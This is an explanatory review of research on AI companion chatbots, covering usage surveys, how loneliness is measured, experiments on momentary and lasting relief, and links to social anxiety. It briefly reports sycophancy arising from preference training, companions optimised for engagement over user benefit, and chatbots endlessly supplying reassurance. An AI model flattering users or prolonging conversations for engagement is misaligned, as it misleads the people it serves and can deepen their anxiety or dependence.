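# AI companions: relief from loneliness and anxiety, and their gradual influence on users

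## What are AI companions, and how are their effects on people measured?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone talks to for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some companies build apps for this purpose. Replika gives each user one virtual friend or partner to name and shape, and Character.AI offers a large cast of characters, many created by other users. Other people talk about their day or their marriage with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Both kinds of chatbot answer at any hour and cost little or nothing. Researchers want to know whether these conversations relieve loneliness and anxiety, how long any relief lasts, and whether months of use gradually change what users believe, want and do.

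Scholars differ slightly on what makes a chatbot a companion. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an older definition based on ability, which requires the machine to have "social skills that allow it to establish and maintain long-term relationships". *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, bases its definition on use and includes any conversational agent that people treat, or companies market, as a friend, confidant, partner or coach. The definition based on use fits the evidence better, because most people who seek company from a chatbot seek it from an assistant that was not designed as a friend.

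Li and colleagues distinguish therapeutic chatbots from companions. A therapeutic chatbot delivers a structured treatment, such as a course of exercises for depression. The best evidence for short-term relief of symptoms comes from trials of these programs, while there is still little evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness for long. Good results from therapy programs therefore don't necessarily apply to companions such as Replika.

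The distinction between companion apps and assistants is also becoming less clear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as warmth, humour, claimed feelings and signs of investment in the user. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, assigned the scores, so the exact rate deserves some caution.

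### How a companion works

Every current AI companion is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one short piece at a time. At this stage, it is as likely to continue a user's message as to answer it, so developers train it further on examples of requests and good replies. The next step is preference training, in which people compare possible replies and developers adjust the model towards those that people prefer, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. Li and colleagues note that this step makes replies more supportive and more deferential, and that it can go too far and produce sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user's views and choices whether or not they deserve it.

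A companion's personality comes from a persona, plain-language instructions that the software places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The persona might give the companion a name, an age, a backstory and a teasing manner. Users of general-purpose assistants can write similar instructions themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a US survey from May 2026, found that 28% of people who used AI for social or emotional purposes had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality.

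Memory is a piece of software separate from the model. If a user mentions on Monday that her sister has an operation on Thursday, the app saves a short note. When the user writes "hi" on Friday, the app finds the note and passes it to the model with the persona and the latest messages, and the model generates a reply asking how the operation went. The model hasn't changed since Monday, so all the continuity comes from the notes. Some apps also message the user first. At a set time or on a saved date, the app requests an opening line from the model and sends it as a phone notification that looks much like a text from a friend.

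Names, voices and remembered details encourage anthropomorphism, or ascribing human qualities such as feelings and intentions to a machine. They probably also encourage self-disclosure, or sharing personal facts and feelings, though Li and colleagues treat the influence of particular design features as a hypothesis. Hwang and colleagues draw on the psychologist Nicholas Epley's account, in which three things make people anthropomorphise: having human qualities in mind that could apply, needing to deal effectively with the thing in front of them, and lacking strong connections to other people. If the last is right, lonely people will be more inclined than others to anthropomorphise a chatbot, which is important for interpreting the surveys.

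The developer's aim also matters. Microsoft's XiaoIce is an early example. Its developers, who reported more than 660 million users, judged it partly by the number of conversational turns per session, which rises when people keep talking, whether or not the conversation helps them.

### How many people use them

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample chosen to match the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% turned to general-purpose assistants and only 5% to products designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to use AI for these purposes, and heavy users of AI in general were more likely by a factor of about eleven.

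US estimates depend on what the survey asks. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, at Elon University, counted 27% of adult internet users as companion users, but it included anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves, as two-thirds of the group had. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when feeling lonely, and 9% of the group had used one for romantic chat. ChatGPT again dominated, with 83% of the group having used it in the past six months, compared with 8% for Character.AI. Pew Research Center asked a narrower question in February 2026 and got a lower total, with about one in ten US adults saying they ever use chatbots for emotional support (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, it was one in five (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

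The widest survey of young people is Gallup's, published in November 2026, which covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, a medium rating of the AI companionship was more common than a high or a low one, but nearly half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

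Survey results for US teenagers differ more widely. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Pew in the autumn of 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* summarises an earlier report by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that 72% had used an AI companion, including those who had tried one only once, and 33% had used one for social interaction and relationships.

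The wording of a question can greatly change how many students appear to use AI for companionship, even within one group. The Jed Foundation (2026), a US suicide-prevention charity, collected data from more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. A little over one in ten said they talk to AI for companionship, but nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Evidently, many teenagers turn to a chatbot when they feel bad without thinking of it as a companion. The students all came from schools enrolled in the charity's programmes, so they may not be typical of the country. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives newer figures from Common Sense Media, which show that 47% of teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly but don't separate companionship from other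 uses.

### What researchers mean by loneliness

Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants, so counting friends does not measure it. A widower who sees his daughter once a week may be content. In the Gallup study, 93% of the young people had a close friend they met in person. Yet even among those with low attachment to digital life, 20% reported marked loneliness, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the results.

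Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels now. Researchers typically measure it by asking people to rate their loneliness, on a scale such as 0 to 100, just before and just after a conversation. Lasting loneliness is how lonely a person generally feels. Researchers usually measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced in 1978. The current version has twenty questions, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", "How often do you feel left out?" and "How often do you feel that there are people you can talk to?" People answer each on a four-step scale from never to always. Researchers reverse the scores of the positively worded questions, then add up all the scores. Totals range from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean greater loneliness. None of the questions uses the word "lonely", which helps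 when people would be embarrassed to call themselves that. Large surveys often use a three-question version about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

A companion could lower momentary loneliness every evening and leave the UCLA score unchanged, much as a painkiller can ease each headache without making headaches rarer. So a drop after fifteen minutes of chat is not evidence of a drop over a year. The scale is also harder to interpret for people who have grown close to a chatbot. Someone who talks to Replika every night might say that they never lack companionship and also that there are no people they can talk to. Their total then depends partly on whether they count the chatbot as company, which the scale, published in 1978, was not designed to address.

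### What each kind of study can show

A survey taken at a single time can show how common something is and what goes along with it, but not what causes what. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and the Jed Foundation found the same among students who used AI for companionship. This pattern could appear even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, because lonely students may be more likely to start using them. Suppose that a school has 1,000 students, 200 of them lonely, and that half of the lonely students and a fifth of the others try a chatbot for company. If the chatbots have no effect on loneliness, 100 of the 260 users (38%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 740 non-users (14%), so loneliness is nearly three times as common among users.

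This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Gallup's researchers warned that their data could not rule it out. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, gave the same warning in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The developmental psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest effects in both directions, with distressed children seeking out AI and the AI use then perhaps worsening their distress.

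By surveying the same people repeatedly, researchers can check whether chatbot use in January predicts loneliness in June among people who were equally lonely in January, and whether loneliness in January predicts later chatbot use. They can also observe how a relationship forms. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 companion users once, then had 110 of them talk weekly for four weeks to a plain chatbot that was new to them. From the third week, participants' views of the new chatbot began to converge on their views of their own companions, a change that the single survey could not have detected. Even when the order of events is clear, a third factor could explain the link, such as a divorce in March that increases both chatbot use and loneliness. People also drop out of these studies, and those who leave may differ from those who stay.

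A randomised trial deals with the third factor by assigning people to conditions by chance. Lonely people and people about to divorce are then spread roughly evenly across the groups, so a later difference between groups can be attributed to the condition. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial with the 2,028 adults from their survey. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a model, from very warm to very cold, and to conversations about either emotional topics or UK politics. They also randomised whether the model had access to earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

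A trial can only show differences between the conditions it compares. Comparing warm versions with cold ones doesn't show how either compares with hardly using a chatbot at all, so the team ran another trial in which 1,506 different people from the same pool had one conversation and came back a month later. Trials are also a weaker guide to companions in particular, because participants talk for a set time at a researcher's request, while the users who worry clinicians most chose their companion and may talk for hours. Developers also keep changing the models, personas and memory features, so a trial's result is specific to the version tested.

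Studies use different scales, which makes their results hard to compare. The usual remedy is an effect size, which expresses a difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For two groups the common version is Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ SD

If one group ends a trial with an average UCLA score of 44 and the other with 42, and the SD is 10, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person in the less lonely group is less lonely than 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The figure is 69% for a d of 0.5 and 79% for a d of 0.8.

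Effect size differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference. A trial with thousands of participants can leave little doubt that an effect exists and is tiny. Because d describes an average, a value of 0.2 could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less lonely, or that a few people became much less lonely while the rest did not change.

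## Why does talking to an AI companion ease loneliness and anxiety in the moment?

People tend to feel a little less lonely after fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot than before. The main evidence comes from a set of experiments by Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and three co-authors. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the idea came from a 2022 case study of the app Replika, whose investors told De Freitas that reducing loneliness was one of its main features. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) first released the experiments as a working paper, and the *Journal of Consumer Research* later published a revised article, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). Study numbers are one higher in the working paper, so Study 2 in the article is Study 3 there.

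Study 1, an analysis of app-store reviews, can only suggest that people use companions because they are lonely. The team trained a language model to recognise mentions of loneliness in about 47,000 reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of the Replika reviews but only 0.4% of the ChatGPT reviews. Replika users who mentioned it gave the app 4.73 stars on average, compared with 3.96 from those who didn't. But a lonely user who got nothing from Replika may have deleted it without writing a review, and lonely people may rate such apps more generously.

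The working paper also covers two days of real conversations on Cleverbot. Users mentioned being lonely in 4.9% of the 3,201 conversations. These conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the others.

### Loneliness before and after a chat

In Study 2, run in April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and randomly assigned each of them to one fifteen-minute activity. Some chatted by text with an AI companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 with instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. A fifth group chatted with Jessie after being told that it was a person. Everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment, just before and just after the activity, using the three-question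 version of the UCLA loneliness scale with 100-point answers.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Cohen's d (positive = less lonely) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| AI companion, believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

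The companion lowered loneliness by about 7 points, or 20% of the starting level, which is a small effect by the usual convention. De Freitas's newspaper column in To Vima gives the drop as 20 percentage points. That figure matches the relative drop, so readers could easily think the effect was three times as large as it was.

The article concludes that the companion worked as well as talking to another person. The two drops were almost identical, but groups of about 50 people are too small to establish that two effects are equal. The other person was also a stranger from the same website, communicating by text, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot helps as much as a friend. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer period of daily texting and found better results with a randomly chosen fellow student than with a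 chatbot.

The comparison with YouTube is also less clear than it looks, because the working paper tests the change in each group separately. The drop in loneliness after the companion was statistically significant and the drop after YouTube (3 points) narrowly missed significance, but this doesn't show that the two drops differed. People who sat alone doing nothing for fifteen minutes became lonelier, so part of the companion's advantage over doing nothing comes from that increase.

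The team also excluded about half of its recruits for failing a comprehension check. Most of them had gotten one confusing item wrong, and the results held when the team added them back in.

Before the fifteen minutes began, participants predicted how they would feel at the end, using a score that combined loneliness and lack of connection. People expected to score 43.6 after talking to the companion but scored 34.5, so they had underestimated the benefit (d = 0.47). They underestimated the benefit of YouTube by nearly as much and predicted the effect of talking to a person fairly accurately, so the error wasn't specific to AI. De Freitas and colleagues worry that people who expect nothing from a companion will never try one.

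A year later the underestimate had shrunk. In a week-long experiment, 246 people who only imagined using the chatbot predicted an average drop of 4.4 points per session, while those who used it had an average drop of 5.9. The difference was not significant on any single day. It became significant only when the team pooled all seven days and treated each person's daily answers as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty of the result. The authors suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised expectations in the meantime.

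### A week of daily conversations

That week-long experiment, the article's Study 3, took place in April 2024. The team randomly assigned people either to talk to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day or just to rate their loneliness once a day. In the chatbot group 314 people completed all seven days, and in the control group 362 did. Jessie now ran on GPT-4 and could use saved summaries of earlier conversations. If the user went quiet for two minutes, the software prompted Jessie to check in.

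Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and similar on the other six. People who sent more messages had slightly larger drops. One participant wrote that "it feels really amazing to have someone (or something...I guess?) listen".

The relief didn't build up from one day to the next. Loneliness gradually fell over the week, but it fell at least as much among people who only filled in a survey, so the chatbot probably wasn't the reason. The working paper gives the control group's average for three of the days, ranging from 33 to 37, which is close to the chatbot group's average before a chat. People with a chatbot seem to have arrived at each session about as lonely as people without one, then felt better for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", and De Freitas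 (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, agrees that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

Even right after a chat, people were significantly less lonely than the control group on only four of the seven days. On the third day the gap was only 3 points and could easily have been due to chance. More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%). The results were similar when the team included the dropouts and when it matched the two groups on demographics, but this matching can't correct for people who left because they disliked talking to a chatbot.

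People who rate their loneliness before and after talking to a caring chatbot can guess what the researchers hope to find. In the working paper's last experiment, a robustness check like the one in the article's Study 5, the team therefore asked about loneliness only once, at the end. Among 713 people, loneliness averaged 25.6 for those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who had talked to a chatbot that would only discuss grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion (d = 0.40). So the effect does not depend on the first questionnaire, although participants could still have guessed the purpose from the questions at the end.

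The participants in these experiments were online survey workers in the United States whose average loneliness scores were in the 30s or low 40s out of 100. They talked to a chatbot the researchers had designed to be caring. De Freitas and colleagues caution that apps built for other purposes may not give the same relief, and the column in To Vima notes that some companion apps focus on being exciting.

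### Feeling heard

The team attributes the relief to feeling heard, the sense that a listener has taken in one's words with attention, understanding and respect. If someone writes that her manager has taken her off a project, an assistant might list steps for raising the matter with the manager. A companion is more likely to reply that this must hurt after months of work, and to ask how she found out. That reply repeats what she said, names a feeling and invites her to go on, as a good listener would. It can make her feel understood whether or not the chatbot understands anything.

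There was already evidence that empathetic listening from another person eases loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite a programme in which trained callers phoned participants for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and listened with empathy. Participants were less lonely after four weeks.

Study 4 compared the roles of feeling heard and conversational skill. In May 2024, 1,381 people each spent fifteen minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was Jessie, another was a general assistant told to be formal and concise and to avoid anything personal, and the third was the chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Afterwards, people rated statements about feeling heard, such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and about the chatbot's skill, such as "The chatbot was able to keep track of context".

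| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness (points) | Feeling heard (out of 100) | Skill (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companion | 8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited chatbot | −0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The team ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one group's advantage is statistically explained by each of the things people rated. The companion gave 6.6 points more relief than the formal assistant. Feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 of those points and skill for about 1.2. (The two add up to slightly more than 6.6 because the small remainder was negative.) The working paper's text gives the 1.2 for skill as the figure for the limited chatbot and 2.7 as the figure for the assistant, but the two seem to be swapped. People rated the companion's skill 31 points above the limited chatbot's and only 13 points above the assistant's, so the larger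 figure should belong to the limited chatbot.

The fivefold difference between feeling heard and skill in these numbers comes mainly from how much each rating changed when the same model was instructed to be caring. Feeling heard rose by 46 points and perceived skill by only 13. Per point of rating, the same figures imply that feeling heard went with about 0.13 points less loneliness and skill with about 0.09, so skill matters too.

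A more basic weakness in the analysis is that De Freitas and colleagues randomised which chatbot people talked to but could not randomise how heard people felt. After the chat, participants rated how heard they felt at about the same time as they rated their loneliness, so someone whose mood had lifted for another reason might well have rated the chatbot more generously. Unlike the assistant, the companion also had a human name and no label marking each message as AI-generated. The experiment shows convincingly that a caring chatbot reduces loneliness more than a formal one. The most likely explanation is that it makes people feel heard, and users' own accounts support this.

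Today's general-purpose assistants are probably more like the companion than this experiment suggests, because the experiment's formal assistant had instructions to avoid emotion. Real assistants are often warm, and Kirk and colleagues' scores suggest that models have been getting warmer. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day may get much of the relief a companion would give.

### Availability, disclosure and distraction

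Constant availability is so far only a proposed explanation. In a theoretical classification, De Freitas argues that companions are unusual among the things people become attached to because they respond, seem to empathise, validate, don't judge and are always there. A friend may do several of these things but isn't always available. Availability can't explain the results of the experiments, since everyone had assigned sessions and the formal assistant was just as available as Jessie. It probably affects how often people can get relief and whether they can get it when they feel worst.

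Disclosure without fear of judgement has more support as an explanation, though these experiments don't isolate its effect. Interviewees in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of why people use companions, said they told AI things they would not tell the people in their lives. One said, "I can tell it anything. It's not going to judge." Putting a private feeling into words might help in itself, or only because nobody will think less of the speaker.

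Comparing an AI companion with journaling tests whether disclosure alone is enough, because a diary doesn't reply. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's account of a seminar that De Freitas gave, reports that the companion reduced loneliness more than journaling did and concludes that self-disclosure alone does not explain the effect. Receiving a reply evidently contributes to the relief as well.

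This does not settle whether freedom from judgement matters, since writing in a diary is also free from judgement. The closest thing to a test is the group in Study 2 that talked to Jessie believing Jessie was a person. If people benefited mainly because no human was listening, this group should have benefited less, but its loneliness fell by 10 points, more than in any other group. The evidence is weak because the team analysed only the 32 people who believed the story, 37% of those who talked to the disguised chatbot, and they may have been the ones whose conversations went best.

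Distraction from being alone may well explain some of the relief, given the 3-point drop after YouTube. But the formal assistant could also keep people occupied with any topic for fifteen minutes, and it had only a quarter of the companion's effect. The published article rules out both distraction and disclosure as sufficient explanations.

### Does it also ease anxiety?

There is less evidence on anxiety. De Freitas and colleagues designed their experiments around loneliness, and studies of anxiety mostly measure how anxious people are in general, not how they feel just after a chat. It's plausible that a chat calms people at the time, because a worried person puts the worry into words, gets a sympathetic answer within seconds and runs little risk of embarrassment. But the claim is supported mostly by its plausibility and by users' accounts.

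Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, followed 176 South Korean university students who were new to Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student. The researchers encouraged them to chat with it at least three times a week for four weeks in the autumn of 2023. Social anxiety, the fear of judgement or embarrassment in front of other people, fell from 25.3 to 23.2 on the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, a 24-item questionnaire. This was a statistically significant but small drop of about 0.15 standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, loneliness fell by a similar amount. Depression, stress and general anxiety (worry that goes beyond social situations) did not change. The students had little general anxiety to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

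The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the students would have become less anxious anyway. They started out more socially anxious than the average Korean student, and people who score unusually high on a questionnaire tend to score closer to average the next time. They may also have relaxed as the term went on. Ratings of both positive and negative feelings fell over the four weeks, which might mean the students gave milder answers as they got used to the survey.

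Social anxiety may change a lot for reasons other than chatbot support. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) found that Chinese vocational students' average social anxiety fell by 7 points on an 80-point scale, or more than half a standard deviation, between the first weeks of term and the middle of term, while the support they felt they got from chatbots hardly changed. The change in Kim and colleagues' students is modest by comparison.

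Students who told Luda more about themselves were less lonely at the end, after accounting for how lonely they were at the start. This fits the idea that disclosure helps, but students who were already feeling better may have found it easier to open up. When the researchers asked about their experiences, 59 students mentioned Luda's empathy, 25 its listening and 24 its availability, but 54 mentioned its poor memory and 13 said it messaged them too much.

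PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer Chinese study of severely lonely students, whose social anxiety also decreased while they used Replika.

### How relief can keep anxiety going

In the standard account behind cognitive behavioural therapy, people stay anxious partly because they do things that bring quick relief. Suppose a student dreads asking her classmates whether she can join their study group, so she asks a chatbot to explain the coursework instead. Her dread goes away, which makes her more likely to avoid asking next time. She also doesn't find out that her classmates would probably have said yes. Therapists treat this kind of fear by helping people face the situation in manageable steps and learn that the outcome they fear is unlikely or bearable.

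Repeated reassurance-seeking works in much the same way. The student messages a friend, gets a short reply and asks the chatbot whether the friend is angry. The chatbot says this is unlikely, and she relaxes. But no answer can make her certain, so the doubt returns and she asks again. She learns to get rid of doubt by asking, and gets little practice at letting it pass. A human friend would eventually tire of the question or tell her to stop worrying, but a chatbot will answer as readily the twentieth time as the first. The availability that makes companions comforting could therefore also make this habit easier to keep up.

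The student could instead rehearse her request with a companion, find the words and then go and ask. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which draws partly on 18 interviews, reports that companions offered validation and a place to rehearse social situations, but also carried risks of over-reliance and withdrawal. De Freitas cites a survey in which 18% of US teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. Whether practice helps with anxiety presumably depends on whether the user goes on to have the real conversation.

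Hu's study comes closest to testing the avoidance account. Hu surveyed students at four vocational colleges in Jiangxi and Guangdong, China, three times during the spring term of 2026, about eight weeks apart, and matched the answers of 1,200 of them. All had recently used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Doubao or DeepSeek, for an average of 38 minutes a day. They rated how much support they felt they got from it, with items such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for", and completed questionnaires on loneliness, depression and social interaction anxiety, which includes feeling tense around people they don't know well.

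Among students who were equally anxious before, those who were 1 SD higher on chatbot support at one survey scored about 0.16 SD higher on social anxiety at the next, or around 2 points out of 80. This was true in both intervals between surveys. Students with higher social anxiety were in turn lonelier at the survey after that.

Yet chatbot support also predicted lower loneliness in the second interval. A student with 1 SD more support was predicted to have 0.17 SD less loneliness, a little under 1 point on a scale from 8 to 32. In the first interval, the link was close to zero and not significant. The indirect path, in which chatbot support predicted more anxiety and anxiety predicted more loneliness, was weaker, at 0.04 SD over the whole term. The findings on anxiety and loneliness are compatible, since a student might feel less alone with a chatbot for company but no more comfortable with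 classmates.

Average social anxiety fell over the term, but students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to end up more anxious than others who had started at the same level. This pattern could appear whether or not chatbots helped anxious students avoid people. Hu did not measure avoidance, reassurance-seeking or how much time students spent with others, and warns against reading the results as evidence that chatbots replaced real relationships. Students who are anxious by temperament may find chatbots more comforting than other students do, and adjusting for an earlier anxiety score only partly removes such lasting differences between people. Hu tried a model that separates these differences from changes within each person, but it failed to produce a stable solution.

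Other problems make the exact figures doubtful, so no single coefficient from this study deserves much weight. Hu adjusted the statistical model after the first version fitted the data poorly. The study recruited whole classes, but the data don't show who was in which class, so the analysis treats classmates as unrelated and may overstate the precision of its results. The depression results are also hard to reconcile. The average score barely moved between the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), but the share of students above the threshold for moderate symptoms supposedly jumped from 55% to 73%.

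The link between chatbot support and later loneliness also depended on support from other people. Among students who began the term with strong support from family and friends, each extra SD of chatbot support at the middle survey went with 0.29 SD less loneliness at the end. Among students with little such support, the figure was 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero. These students got no measurable relief from loneliness, although nothing in the data suggests that the chatbot made them lonelier. The link between chatbot support and later social anxiety was weaker for the well-supported students.

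## Does the relief last through weeks of daily use?

People who talked to De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each chat, but before the next one they were about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. Other researchers have run randomised trials of two to six weeks, mostly measuring lasting loneliness with a version of the UCLA scale. In most of them, people who chatted every day ended up no less lonely than the comparison group. Only one app reduced loneliness slightly, but its chatbot also encouraged users to do things with other people.

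### Chatting compared with other daily activities

In a trial led from the University of British Columbia (UBC), Li, Folk and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends and haven't yet made new ones. The team randomly assigned them to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, some texted another new student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. All completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15.

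Sam ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the team drew on relationship research to make it as good a friend as possible. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that Sam listened actively, validated feelings, showed enthusiasm for good news and remembered earlier conversations. The team asked students to send at least one message a day, and both those paired with a person and those paired with Sam sent around eight to ten a day.

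Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam or wrote a sentence, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For someone who starts at 44 on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale, those are drops of about 4 points and 1 point. Only the students with human partners felt less isolated and had a more positive mood.

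According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students who chatted with the chatbot Sam reported less negative mood afterward than students who wrote a one-sentence diary entry. But after two weeks of daily chats, they were as lonely as the diary group.

The students with human partners ended up significantly less lonely than the diary group, but the students with Sam did not. This is weaker evidence of a gap between Sam and a human partner than it may seem, for the same reason as in the YouTube comparison. Despite its title, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a thesis on the same experiment, concludes only that texting a peer "may be more effective".

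Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared Replika, a commercial companion, with word games. They recruited 183 adults aged 18 to 72 through Prolific, a website for paid research, and randomly assigned them to spend ten minutes a day on one or the other for 21 days. The games were the *New York Times*'s Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections, which, like Replika, involve typing words alone on a phone or computer and offer something new each day. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task 6.6 days a week on average.

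Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The researchers measured social health with 18 questions about things like belonging, friendships and family. The result is good evidence against a large average benefit or harm from three weeks of Replika, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. By a standard calculation, with fewer than 80 people in each group, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time.

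The groups did differ for a while in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 after one week, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant by day 21. The questions asked only whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Guingrich and Graziano describe the higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people, but someone who felt worse, or who looked forward to talking to Replika, could have given the same answers.

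Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues with 149 participants. One group talked to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini about personal and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, and the other used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also reported liking time with other people more as the weeks passed.

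### Why might a fellow student help more?

Sam failed to reduce loneliness despite its warmth. Li and colleagues used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored substantially higher on empathy and engagement than the human partners did. But the students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to another student.

The researchers suggest that people need to give support as well as receive it. If a student's partner admits to being homesick and he cheers her up, he has evidence that he matters to someone. Sam, the chatbot, could comfort him but had no homesickness for him to respond to. With a chatbot, Li told UBC, "you never have the chance to give something back".

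This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because Li and colleagues randomised whom students texted, not whether they had a chance to help. The students may have shown Sam less empathy because Sam had no troubles. A direct test could compare Sam with a version that mentioned problems and asked for advice, though a chatbot that pretends to need its user would raise concerns.

A human partner also offers things besides support. Two new students are going through the same change, so a reply of "me too" can be reassuring even without much empathy. A student can invite her partner to a study group or a game night, where he might meet several more people. About a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details. On the UCLA scale, students report whether there are people they can talk to, so a student who has just met someone new can truthfully give a less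 lonely answer. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from making that acquaintance, regardless of what the two wrote to each other.

The comparison also wasn't perfectly even. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in person in the laboratory before they started texting. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and a university offers plenty of chances to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The researchers also stress that Sam didn't make the students lonelier on average.

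### People who see the chatbot as humanlike

Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether Replika's effects depended on how much people anthropomorphised it, which they measured with 22 questions about abilities such as feeling pain, planning actions and being conscious.

People who wanted company more on the first day went on to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Loneliness on the first day had no such link (0.03). This does not fit well with the idea that lonely people are especially inclined to anthropomorphise. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that anthropomorphism depends instead on the motivation to connect, which some people lose after being lonely for a long time.

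People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (0.52). The reported effects were mostly good. In a mediation analysis, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company at the start and reporting an effect on one's social life. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this to mean that people who treat a chatbot as if it were a person apply the mental habits they use with people, and so carry more over from one to the other.

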